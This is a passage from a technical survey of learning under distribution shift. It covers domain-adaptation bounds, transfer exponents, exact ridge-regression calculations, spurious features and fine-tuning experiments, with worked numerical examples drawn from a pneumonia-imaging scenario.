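For matched features and class frequencies of 50% and 90%, the theorem gives a bound of only 0.07, while the direct argument gives 0.4. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. Matching can also fail when class frequencies are equal. In their folded interval example, half of the inputs are positive in both domains, so the bound is 0, but the two errors add up to 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently gives a small example in which the training objective of many matching methods is as low as possible while the target error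 is arbitrarily bad.

### Matching within each class

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the lower bound to any number of classes and propose a way to avoid it. They aim to match the feature distributions of the two domains within each class rather than overall. Features satisfy generalised label shift if their distribution among patients with pneumonia is the same in both domains, and so is their distribution among patients without it, even if the class frequencies differ. The lung shadow from the example above meets this condition.

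Under generalised label shift, a classifier that uses these features has the same error rate on each class in both domains. Its overall error in each domain is an average of those rates, weighted by how common the classes are, so the two overall errors add up to at most twice the largest class error rate. For example, a classifier that misses 5% of pneumonia cases and gives false alarms for 10% of other patients has an error of 7.5% on the source and 5.5% on the target. These add up to 13%, compared with a minimum of 40% for features that match overall.

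Matching features directly within target classes requires target labels, so the method reweights the source classes instead. With the frequencies above, each source patient with pneumonia gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each source patient without it gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The network then matches the target features to the weighted source features.

The weights depend on the target's class frequencies, which the learner can estimate from its own predictions. Suppose the classifier above predicts "yes" for 86.5% of target patients. If a share p of them have pneumonia, it should predict "yes" for 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to 0.865 gives p = 0.9. In tests by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, adding such weights improved three existing adaptation methods, and the gains were largest when class frequencies differed most between source and target.

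However, the estimate is valid only if generalised label shift holds, and matching the weighted features doesn't guarantee that it does. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if each class falls entirely within its own region of the feature space in both domains, but the learner can't check this condition without target labels. In the folded interval example, a classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on every target input. It still predicts "yes" for half of those inputs, so the estimated weights are 1, the features already match, and the learner can't detect the error.

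### What a few target labels add

In the scanner example, one target label would tell the learner whether the target images are all "yes" or all "no". Real problems have more than two possibilities, and how much a target label helps depends on how much the learner can already infer from the source data. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure this with a transfer exponent.

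Let e_S(h) be a classifier's excess source error, the amount by which its source error exceeds the lowest in the class, and let e_T(h) be the same for the target. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant k satisfies

k · e_S(h) ≥ e_T(h)^ρ for every h in the class

With k = 1, an excess source error of 0.01 guarantees an excess target error of at most 0.01 if ρ = 1 and at most 0.1 if ρ = 2.

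The exponent ρ can be favourable even when the divergence is large. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct cut-off is 1/2 in both domains. The divergence is 1/2, so for a cut-off rule with a source error of 1%, the domain-adaptation bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 51%. But a rule whose cut-off is misplaced by 0.02 has a source error of 1% and a target error of 2%. The target error is always at most twice the source error, so ρ is 1.

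Here, ρ depends on how many source cases lie near the correct cut-off. If there are few, a misplaced cut-off causes few source errors. For example, if the source density near the correct cut-off is proportional to the distance from it, the source error grows with the square of the misplacement while the target error grows in proportion to the misplacement, so ρ is 2. Swapping source and target gives a ρ of 1, so transfer can be easier in one direction than in the other. ρ can also be below 1 when the source has more borderline cases than the target or cleaner labels, which makes source examples more useful than target examples.

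If the labels have no noise and the same classifier is best in both domains, n_S source examples are about as useful as n_S^(1/ρ) target examples, as *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) explains. The table ignores constants and the size of the class.

| ρ | Target labels worth as much as 1,000,000 source examples |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
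| 3 | 100 |

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no learner can guarantee a faster rate than the better of training on the source data alone and training on the target data alone. It is hard to know which is better, because a comparison on n_T held-out target cases is accurate only to about 1/√n_T. For example, 100 cases are too few to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point between two classifiers. Their method instead keeps every classifier whose error on the target sample is statistically close to the lowest, then chooses the one among them that fits the source data best. This method gets close to the best rate without being given ρ.

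The exponent also determines how to divide a labelling budget between source and target data. For a class of VC dimension 10 with ρ = 2, reaching an excess target error of 10% takes on the order of 100 target labels or 1,000 source labels. Reaching 1% takes on the order of 1,000 target labels or 100,000 source labels. Each target label therefore replaces more source labels as the required error shrinks, about 10 at 10% and about 100 at 1%.

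These figures assume that the best source classifier is also the best on the target. If it isn't, its excess target error sets a floor for learning from the source alone. With a floor of 5% and a VC dimension of 10, learning from more than about 10/0.05 = 200 target labels works better than learning from any number of source examples. The floor corresponds to a term in Sloman and colleagues' bound that source data also can't reduce, the distance between P* and the target.

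Pooling the two datasets doesn't remove the problem, because a million source examples outweigh a few hundred target labels. *Help Me Help You* (2024) shows that pooling does not always achieve the best possible rate, and neither does using held-out target data to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained predictor. It also describes problems in which a learner that combines both datasets well can beat the rates that Hanneke and Kpotufe's approach achieves. This gain does not occur when the loss and the model class are both convex.

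The exponent ρ depends on both the domains and the model class, so *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) defines a separate exponent for each class. If enlarging the class leaves the lowest source and target errors unchanged, the inequality has to hold for more classifiers, so ρ can only stay the same or rise. The larger class can therefore make source data less useful even though the best classifier hasn't changed.

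### Worst cases and ordinary shifts

The impossibility theorems prove that every learner fails on some problem, but not that such problems are common. Their proofs fix the learner and then choose the target labels, which need not be plausible. In the scanner example, an image with a brightness of 500 is "no" while images with 499 and 501 may be "yes", a pattern a doctor would immediately rule out. Hanneke and Kpotufe's lower bound is also a worst case over all problems with a given exponent. The limit for matched features, by contrast, holds for every problem in which the class frequencies differ.

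Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels is enough to rule out the scanner example. Redko and colleagues describe a guarantee based on this assumption for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. The guarantee also assumes covariate shift and sufficient overlap between the domains, and it requires no target data. But it can require a very large amount of source data. Suppose every input feature lies between 0 and 1, inputs with different labels are at least 0.2 apart, and each region is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. To guarantee an error of at most 10% with 90% probability, the formula requires 16 million source examples for inputs with one feature and about 180 billion for inputs with two, while a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 features.

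So the positive guarantees are also far too pessimistic to describe ordinary shifts. The pneumonia network still ranked patients far better than chance in Indiana, and the NIH network even performed better in Hanoi than at NIH.

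## Exact calculations in simple models

For some linear models, researchers can calculate the target error exactly instead of bounding it. These calculations show how much the conflict between fitting the source data and resisting distribution shift depends on what changes between source and target.

### A penalty and two features

Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. It picks the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, which is η times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data and uncorrelated features that average zero, it sets each weight separately. A feature with variance v and true effect β gets the weight b that minimises v(b − β)² + ηb², which is

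b = βv/(v + η)

The penalty shrinks every weight, and shrinks those of low-variance features most. If a feature's effect at the target is β′, the feature adds v(b − β′)² to the target error. This is a special case of a formula in Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. Errors in this section exclude noise in the outcome.

For example, suppose a model predicts the severity of pneumonia from the size of a lung shadow (variance 1) and the brightness of a metal marker (variance 0.25). Both have an effect of 1 at the source. The last three columns give the target error if one effect changes and the other stays at 1.

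| Penalty η | Shadow weight | Marker weight | Source error | Marker effect falls to 0 | Marker effect rises to 2 | Shadow effect falls to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.12 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.41 |

If the marker loses its effect, fitting the source data conflicts with resisting the shift. A penalty of about 0.25 minimizes the target error, cutting it from 0.25 to 0.10, but raises the source error from 0 to 0.10. The penalty can't eliminate the target error because it also shrinks the shadow's weight.

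If the marker's effect doubles, every positive penalty increases the target error, and the best penalty is about −0.12. A negative penalty rewards large weights, but the problem still has a solution as long as η stays above −0.25, the negative of the smallest variance.

If the shadow loses its effect, the penalty suppresses the wrong feature first. The target error falls as the penalty grows, but only because both weights approach zero. The error never gets below about 0.246, which is only slightly below the 0.25 of a model that always predicts zero. A model that used only the marker would have no error.

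### The best penalty for the target

With limited data, a penalty also reduces variance, so some penalty is useful even on the source. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, calculate the target error for p features and n examples as both grow with φ = p/n fixed. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in both domains, their formula simplifies to

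target error = |β′ − cβ|² + φc²/(1 − φc²) × [σ² + (1 − c)²|β|²]

Here β and β′ are the lists of source and target effects, |β|² is the sum of the squared source effects, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The share c of each effect that the learner keeps on average falls as the penalty rises. The first term depends on the target, while the second comes from the limited sample and is the same in both domains.

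When the effects don't change, the best penalty is φσ²/|β|². The table gives the best penalties when there are two examples per feature and |β|² = 1.

| Effects at the target | Best penalty, noise variance 1 | Best penalty, noise variance 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as large | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Twice as large | 0.08 | −0.05 |

In the first row with noise variance 1, the source's best penalty gives a target error of 0.25, and the target's own best penalty gives 0.11. Patil and colleagues also found this kind of change in real images of handwritten digits. The best penalty was 1.03 before they removed any digits from the test set, 0.48 without the digit 4, 0.00 without 3 and 4, and −0.48 without 2, 3 and 4.

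Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty is the same for every target if only the inputs shift and the effects are random with no preferred direction. A developer could then tune the penalty on source data alone. They warn, however, that real effects seldom look like this. When there are more features than examples, the data can't determine every weight, so the learner shrinks its weights even without a penalty. A negative penalty undoes some of that shrinkage, and it can be the best choice if the target inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the outcome.

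### When more source data hurts

Let a = β·β′/|β|² be the overlap between the source effects β and the target effects β′. It is 1 if nothing changes, 0.5 if every effect halves, and 0 if the two sets of effects are unrelated. If some effects vanish and the rest stay the same, a is the share of |β|² that comes from the effects that remain.

Without data, ridge regression predicts zero, and its target error is |β′|² for features with variance 1. With unlimited data it learns β, and its target error is |β − β′|², which is smaller only if a is above 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues show that with the penalty that is best for the source, the error moves steadily from the first value to the second as the sample grows. More source data therefore lowers the target error if a is above 1/2 and raises it if a is below 1/2, however noisy the outcomes are.

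When features have unequal variances, the learner needs more data to learn the effects of the low-variance ones. If those effects change a lot between source and target, the target error first falls and then rises as the source sample grows. If the effects of high-variance features change instead, the error can rise first and then fall.

This negative transfer depends on tuning the penalty for the source. Patil and colleagues prove that if the penalty is instead chosen to minimize target error at each sample size, more data never raises that error, whatever the shift.

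The overlap also matters when a developer goes on to train the model on target data. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, analyses learners that have more features than examples and are penalised for moving away from the source weights. The source penalty that gives the lowest source error is almost never the best one for later training on the target. A stronger penalty is better if a is between 0 and 1, and a weaker one if a is above 1, because the most useful starting point is aβ, not β. With unlimited source data and features of variance 1, ridge regression with source penalty η learns β/(1 + η), so the best η for transfer is 1/a − 1. For a = 0.8 that is 0.25, although the best η for the source task is 0.

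Hedges finds that when all features have equal variance, the number of target examples doesn't affect whether starting from the source weights beats starting from zero. With no noise and no source penalty, the threshold is again a = 1/2. A strong enough source penalty makes transfer helpful for any positive a, because it shrinks the source weights to a small step from zero in a useful direction.

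### More parameters under covariate shift

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study the case where the effects stay the same and only the inputs shift. They start with linear regression without a penalty, on more examples than features. Along each direction of the input space, let v be the variance at the source and r the variance at the target. The target error is

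σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × (average of r/v)

For example, suppose the source inputs have variance 2 in a third of the directions and 1/2 in the rest. If the target inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the average of r/v is 1.5, so the target error is 50% higher than the source error. If the target variances are instead 8/3 and 1/6 in those same directions, a wider gap than in the source, the average is 2/3 and the target error is a third lower than the source error, so covariate shift can also reduce error.

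Their definition of a harder shift generalises this. Shift 2 is harder than shift 1 if its total variance is at least as large and the ratio of shift 2's variance to shift 1's never rises from the source's low-variance directions to its high-variance ones. Roughly, a harder shift moves the target inputs into directions that the source data cover poorly. Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked, because each is harder in some directions.

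The main results concern random-feature regression. This model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, and ridge regression trains only the second layer. If the total variance of the inputs doesn't change, the squared bias is

average of r × u²

where u is the share of the effect in a given direction that the model, on average, fails to learn. This share is largest in the source's low-variance directions, so a harder shift raises the bias. It also raises the total error, provided that the labels aren't too noisy. The variance usually rises too, but it doesn't have to.

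Adding random features never raises the bias. Once there are more features than examples, and with a negligible penalty, the bias no longer changes. Let k be the number of random features per example. For k above 1, the error in each domain has the form

constant + another constant/(k − 1)

The second term is part of the variance and measures how much the predictions depend on the random draw of features and examples. The next table shows the formulas' results for the source above and the target with equal variances, with two examples per input dimension, a noise variance of 0.1 and a ReLU activation function. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 in both domains.

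| Random features per example | Source error | Target error | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.716 | 0.854 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.508 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.249 | 0.064 |
| Unlimited | 0.109 | 0.162 | 0.053 |

Adding parameters makes the model more robust here because it reduces variance, which this shift magnifies. It doesn't change which directions the model learns well, so a gap of 0.053 remains.

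Both errors are linear in 1/(k − 1), so they are linear in each other. In this example, each fall of 0.1 in the source error comes with a fall of 0.114 in the target error. This linear relation does not hold when there are fewer random features than examples. For ridge regression, *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) finds that the two errors are linearly related only if the shift is independent of the task.

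Fit and robustness improve together in this model because Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the effects are the same in both domains and have no preferred direction. Their setup has no equivalent of the metal marker that a richer model could learn to depend on.

### Conflicts under covariate shift

Correlated features can create a conflict even when the correct rule never changes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) considers a core feature that determines the outcome and a spurious feature that is only correlated with it. Suppose both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 at the source and 0 at the target, where they are independent. Without a penalty and with unlimited data, the learned weights are 1 and 0, which are correct in both domains. With a penalty of η = 0.6, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the error is 0.11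 at the source and 0.31 at the target. The penalty moves weight onto the spurious feature because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

With limited data, some penalty lowers the source error by reducing variance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature, the best penalty for the source lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still grows with the penalty. Strengthening the penalty from zero to that value therefore lowers source error but weakens robustness, the opposite of the marker example. The results differ because the marker helped predict severity at the source, while the spurious feature adds nothing for a learner that fully uses the core feature.

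They also prove that random-feature regression with far more features than examples makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a larger penalty. This larger penalty is positive even if the developer sets the random-feature model's penalty to zero, so the model relies on the spurious feature where unpenalized linear regression would not. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare wide random-feature models with narrower ones rather than with linear regression, so the two results don't conflict.

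A conflict can also arise because the model can't represent the right procedure for every input distribution. Recent work studies this in linear attention, a simplified form of the operation that most language models use to combine parts of their input. The model receives examples of a linear rule, each an input x with its outcome y, and predicts the outcome for a new input. To get the weights for this prediction, it multiplies the average of yx over the examples by a matrix A, which it learned in earlier training.

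*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the exact error when the variances of the inputs change. With many examples, the average of y times x is the true list of effects multiplied by the inputs' covariance matrix, so A has to undo that multiplication. If the training inputs were uncorrelated with variance 1, A leaves the average unchanged. For inputs with variance 2, every prediction is then twice the correct value, which is no better than always predicting zero. Ordinary regression on the same examples would recover the rule, because it uses the covariance of their inputs.

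The rules themselves can also shift. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate the error when the linear rules at test time come from a different distribution than the rules in training. The error contains a misalignment term, which is large if the test rules vary in directions where the training rules varied little. Training on more distinct rules lowers the error for well-aligned tests, but it can raise it for badly aligned ones. Training on the test distribution itself isn't always best either. These results hold for linear rules. If the rule is nonlinear, linear attention learns only its linear part and the rest acts as noise, according to Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*

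Full transformers can behave as the simple theory predicts. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers to infer linear rules from examples, and then changed the rule for the final question only. When the change was large, more examples made the answers worse, and the errors were close to those calculated for ridge regression.

### Shift in a simpler component

In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) study which covariate shifts increase error least. Their result is a bound, though a more detailed one than usual. They assume that the correct prediction from two inputs, x and y, is a sum f(x) + g(y), where f comes from a simpler class than g. For instance, f might be a straight line and g any smooth curve.

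Let ν_xy be the largest factor by which any event involving the inputs x and y is more probable at the target than at the source, and let ν_y be the same factor for events involving y alone. The standard bound multiplies the whole source error by ν_xy. The improved bound first splits the learner's error into errors in f and g. If x and y are correlated, part of the error in f may be predictable from y, and the proof counts that part as an error in g. The rest of the error in f averages zero for every value of y, so it is uncorrelated with the error in g. The source error is therefore exactly E_f + E_g, where E_f and E_g are the averages of the two squared errors.

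The two errors may be correlated at the target, but the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares. And since the error in g depends only on y, the shift can increase it by a factor of at most ν_y. This gives

target error ≤ 2(ν_xy E_f + ν_y E_g)

If the source error is 0.01, E_f accounts for only 0.0002 of it, ν_xy is 50 and ν_y is 2, then the standard bound is 0.5 and the improved bound is 0.06. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that E_f is typically much smaller than E_g, because the learner needs less data to estimate the simpler function. A large shift in x then adds little error.

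Bombari and Mondelli find that learners rely more on spurious features when those features are simpler, which seems to conflict with the result of Simchowitz and colleagues. This reliance comes from the penalty, which moves weight onto a feature with no effect of its own. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner minimises the source error without a penalty and that its class contains the correct rule, which is the same in both domains. Under those assumptions, fitting the source better can only lower the bound. Their theorem would not apply if the effect of the simple feature itself changed, as the marker's did.

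### Random shifts

So far each shift has had a definite direction. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, instead treat a shift as the sum of many small, unpredictable changes, which they consider more realistic for social and economic data. If an outcome has probability p for people with certain characteristics, its probability after the shift is p + S, where S is random with mean zero and variance κp(1 − p), and κ is the strength of the shift. Even a learner that knows p exactly then has an expected squared error of κp(1 − p).

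More generally, the error is the sum, over the shifts, of each shift's strength times the learner's sensitivity to it. Sensitivity here is the variance in the outcome that the learner's inputs don't explain. Unobserved causes, which may change, produce this variance.

Their application is predicting a long-term outcome for newly arrived asylum seekers. Long-term outcomes are available only for an older cohort, and two shifts separate that cohort from the new arrivals. A more recent cohort has short-term outcomes. The standard method learns from the older cohort alone. A hybrid method learns from the older cohort how short-term outcomes predict long-term ones, and applies this to the short-term outcomes of the recent cohort. With unlimited data and weak shifts, the errors are approximately

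standard: κ₁ × V + κ₂ × V

hybrid: κ₁ × V′ + κ₂ × V

where V is the variance left unexplained by a person's characteristics, and V′ is the variance left after adding the short-term outcome. If both strengths are 0.04, V is 0.25 and V′ is 0.10, the errors are 0.020 and 0.014. Bansak and colleagues report that the hybrid method also had substantially lower errors on data from Dutch asylum placements and from a US early education programme.

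In this model, fitting the source less well increases expected error. A learner that predicts p + δ instead of p has an expected squared error of δ² + κp(1 − p), which is smallest when δ = 0. In the earlier examples, a restriction helped because it moved the prediction towards the target. Here, shifts are assumed to average zero, so the average target is p, and moving the prediction away from p doesn't help.

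In the model, adding an input that predicts the outcome even lowers sensitivity, but relying on this result would be a mistake for the pneumonia network. In the earlier confounder example, the pneumonia rate went from 50% to 30% among patients with a marker and from 10% to 30% among those without. With κ = 0.04, the two rates have standard deviations of 10 and 6 percentage points, so changes of 20 points in each are rare under the model. But such changes are expected when a hospital's markers stop tracking its pneumonia rate.

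## Experiments that vary fit and sensitivity in neural networks

In the linear examples, we could specify which effects changed and calculate the result, but with neural networks, researchers have to measure it. They change one thing about how a network learns and record its accuracy on both source and target data. In some of these experiments, raising one accuracy clearly lowers the other, while in others, a change improves both.

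### Separating the size of a shift from sensitivity to it

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers built on a fixed pretrained network. The network turns an image into a list of features z, and training adjusts only the weights w, which give the image a score of w·z. The paper assumes that the features split into stable directions, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and unstable directions, whose relation to it can change. Its bound on target loss goes from source to target in two steps.

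The first step keeps the stable features and the labels as they are at the source, but gives the unstable features the distribution they have at the target. This moves each example's features by some amount Δ along unstable directions, so its score changes by w·Δ. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·z)) for a label y of 1 or −1, never changes by more than the score does. The average loss therefore rises by at most the average of |w·Δ|. The second step changes how common the various stable features are, and C_br is the size of the resulting change in loss. Together,

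target loss ≤ source loss + C_br + average of |w·Δ|

If the root-mean-square shift along any unstable direction is at most ρ, the last term is at most

ρ × ‖w_U‖

where w_U is the part of w that lies in the unstable directions. The size of the shift, ρ, is a property of the environment, and the sensitivity, ‖w_U‖, is a property of the classifier. Unlike Sloman and colleagues' D_learner, the sensitivity can differ between two classifiers from the same model class.

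GRIT finds the unstable directions using pairs of images that differ only in something the classifier should ignore, such as the same bird in front of land and in front of water. It subtracts the features of one image from those of the other, finds the few directions in which these differences are largest, and removes those directions from all features before training the classifier. A common alternative, prediction consistency, keeps every direction but adds a penalty when the two images in a pair get different scores. If the pairs are noisy, the penalty also discourages the classifier from using stable directions.

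Bai and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, training a classifier to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped 25% of the labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the source data, 80% in the other half and 10% in the target. Accuracy on the target was 17.0% with ordinary training, 57.2% with prediction consistency and 67.9% with GRIT. The reported results cover only the target, but a rule that ignores colour can be right on at most 75% of the source data, compared with 85% for a rule that follows colour.

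On bird photographs, GRIT raised accuracy in the worst of four groups (land or water birds on land or water backgrounds) from 52.7% to 70.1%. It raised this accuracy only from 79.8% to 81.9% when the training method already used group labels to minimise the worst group's loss.

Their car experiment also measured the loss in source accuracy. Each image combines an urban or country car with a background and another object, each of which matches the car's type 95% of the time in training. Source accuracy in the table weights each group of test images by how common that group was in training. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest across the eight combinations of car type, matching or mismatched background, and matching or mismatched object. All rows use the same optimiser settings, and GRIT had 256 pairs in each case.

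| Validation criterion | Classifier | Source accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst group | Ordinary training | 96.8% | 20.6% |
| Worst group | GRIT, background pairs | 92.3% | 56.7% |
| Worst group | GRIT, object pairs | 95.5% | 43.8% |
| Worst group | GRIT, half of each | 89.3% | 71.9% |
| Source accuracy | Ordinary training | 97.1% | 27.4% |
| Source accuracy | GRIT, half of each | 95.5% | 51.7% |

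With both kinds of pairs and worst-group validation, GRIT traded 7.5 percentage points of source accuracy for a gain of 51 points in the worst group. GRIT seems to improve both when compared with the paper's main baseline, because that baseline used a learning rate a hundred times smaller than GRIT's and reached a source accuracy of only 83.1%, with large differences between runs.

Removing only one unstable feature lowered accuracy on some images. With background pairs alone, accuracy on images with a mismatched object but a matching background was 68.4%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training. The background still predicted the correct label in those images, but the classifier could no longer use it.

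A further test, on digits with two colour cues that both reverse at the target, varied how well the learner could find the unstable directions. Bai and colleagues had built the features themselves, so they knew the true directions, and removing exactly those gave a target accuracy of 80.3%. GRIT reached 60.5% with 64 noisy pairs and 80.0% with 4,096, while prediction consistency went from 63.8% to 71.4%. Removing directions entirely, as GRIT does, therefore beat the soft penalty of prediction consistency only when there were enough pairs to locate the directions. GRIT's accuracy also depended on how strongly the pairs varied each cue. With 256 pairs, it was 75.9% when they varied both cues equally but only 3.4% when they varied one very weakly.

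These experiments don't show that GRIT would work without any knowledge of the target. Someone has to know what should vary within each pair, and the validation images used to choose settings in the car experiment included 125 from each group, even the rarest. Choosing settings by source accuracy instead cut the worst-group gain by about half.

### Using an unstable feature instead of removing it

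The term ρ‖w_U‖ counts any use of an unstable feature as a risk, but such a feature may still be informative at the target. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, argue for keeping it if it carries information about the label that the stable features don't. The best predictor for a given environment then has a lower expected loss if it uses both kinds of feature, but the best way to use the unstable one may differ between environments.

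For example, suppose cows and camels are equally common, and an animal's blurry outline gives a 60% chance that it is a cow. In the source data, 90% of animals on grass are cows. If outline and background are independent within each species, their odds multiply, so if this animal is on grass, the odds that it is a cow are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or a 93% chance. If only 10% of animals on grass are cows in the target data, the correct odds there are 1.5 × 1/9, or a 14% chance. Ignoring the background gives 60%, which is closer to 14% than 93% is, but less accurate than using the background with its target odds.

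Li and colleagues build on an earlier method that estimates the new link from unlabelled target images. The earlier method measures how often a classifier that uses only outlines labels the grass images as cows, then corrects that share for the classifier's error rates, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues did for class frequencies. The correction needs stable features that are informative and equally reliable in both domains. The earlier method also assumes that the overall share of cows doesn't change. Li and colleagues relax that assumption and also use the background to estimate which environment an image comes from. They report better results on standard benchmarks than methods that use only stable features. Their method adjusts to the target, so these results don't show that a fixed classifier should keep unstable features.

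### Where in a network to match the domains

Another way to reduce sensitivity is to train part of a network, the encoder, to produce features with similar distributions in both domains. The remaining layers, the predictor, turn those features into labels. In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020), Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka varied the depth of each part.

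In one task, the source was handwritten digits and the target was similar digits on coloured backgrounds. Adding layers to the encoder first lowered the target error and then raised it, to 19.8% above its lowest point. In a second task, from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, the rise was 8.8%. Tasks using product reviews and pictures of office objects gave similar U-shaped curves. By contrast, adding seven layers to the predictor in the first task lowered the target error by only 0.9%. Encoder depth affected source error much less than target error, so this is not a trade-off between source and target accuracy, and a developer who looked only at source accuracy would hardly notice the change.

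Chuang and colleagues explain the curve by adding an "embedding complexity" term to the domain-adaptation bound. Two encoders followed by the same predictor will disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The term is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of encoders. A deeper encoder can match the domains more closely, which lowers the divergence between the features, but it also has more ways to match them wrongly, which raises the new term. In their two-dimensional example, positive cases are slightly more common in the source. An unrestricted encoder can fit the source and match the domains perfectly while getting every target label wrong, whereas a linear encoder can't match the domains perfectly but gets the target labels right.

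They also kept the total depth fixed and changed only the layer where the matching takes place. The target error still varied by up to 19.5% in a seven-layer network and 10.4% in a 26-layer one. Moving the matching to another layer doesn't change the whole network's model class, so λ, B and D_learner can't explain the variation.

The type of layer also mattered. Chuang and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with fully connected layers. The target error was then much higher, grew with depth, and exceeded the error without adaptation. The source and target features overlapped, but many target digits had features close to those of source digits from a different class.

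Chuang and colleagues found a partial substitute for the target labels that choosing the matching layer seems to require. They searched for pairs of networks that fit the source data and match the domains but disagree as much as possible on target inputs. Large disagreement means that the training objective does not determine the target labels. In their tests, the layer chosen by this measure was nearly the best. The measure can fail if the networks agree but are all wrong, so the method has to assume that at least one of them is accurate on the target.

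Depth is a crude way to vary complexity, because extra layers also change how training proceeds. The experiments show that encoder depth affects transfer, but they can't separate the effects of a richer hypothesis class from those of changes in training.

### Training the last layer or the whole network

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on their own data. They can update the whole network or only its last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on six source datasets and ten targets. It also tested training the last layer first and then the whole network.

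| What is trained | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first two rows show a trade-off on average, but the individual datasets differ. The trade-off is clearest when the source is ImageNet photographs. Training the whole network gave 81.7% accuracy on the source and 52.4% on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, while training only the last layer gave 79.7% and 70.6%. When the source was sketches and the target was photographs, clip art and paintings, training only the last layer was better by 4.9 percentage points on the source and 24.2 on the target. This dataset shows no trade-off, yet it accounts for about a third of the average difference on the targets. Training the whole network was better on both of the targets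 that closely imitate their source.

Kumar and colleagues explain the harm with a two-layer linear network. For example, suppose an outcome equals x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained feature is also x₁ + x₂, so it's perfect. In the source data, x₂ is always 0. The model predicts

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

and starts from b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v = 0. Training only the last layer raises v to 1, which is correct for every input. Training everything changes v and b₁ but not b₂, because b₂ has no effect on source predictions. In the limit of very small steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so b₁² − v² stays at 1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, at v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The model now fits the source perfectly, but it predicts 0.786x₂ where the answer is x₂.

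Early stopping doesn't help here, because v rises steadily and the prediction for x₂ is even further off before training ends. But if training starts from v = 1, the value the last layer learns on its own, nothing changes and the model stays correct. This is why training the last layer first can help. The pretrained feature also has to be good. If the true outcome were x₁ + 0.8x₂, training everything would come closer to the right answer than training only the last layer.

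The experiments support several parts of this explanation. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, training the whole network averaged 61.3% accuracy on the targets, against 67.1% for training only the last layer. In an animal-recognition task, training the last layer before the whole network made later changes to the features about 20 times smaller. With a weaker pretrained network on the same task, the trade-off disappeared, and training the whole network was more accurate than training only the last layer on both the source (96% against 92%) and the target (71% against 66%).

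Training only the last layer restricts the model class, so in Sloman and colleagues' terms it changes B and D_learner. The two methods that update the whole network start the last layer from different values. They have the same B and D_learner, yet their average target accuracies are 9.6 points apart.

The comparison doesn't isolate the general effect of restricting a learner. Training only the last layer worked well because the frozen layers already held useful information from much larger datasets. A frozen network with random weights would have had no such information to preserve.

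### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

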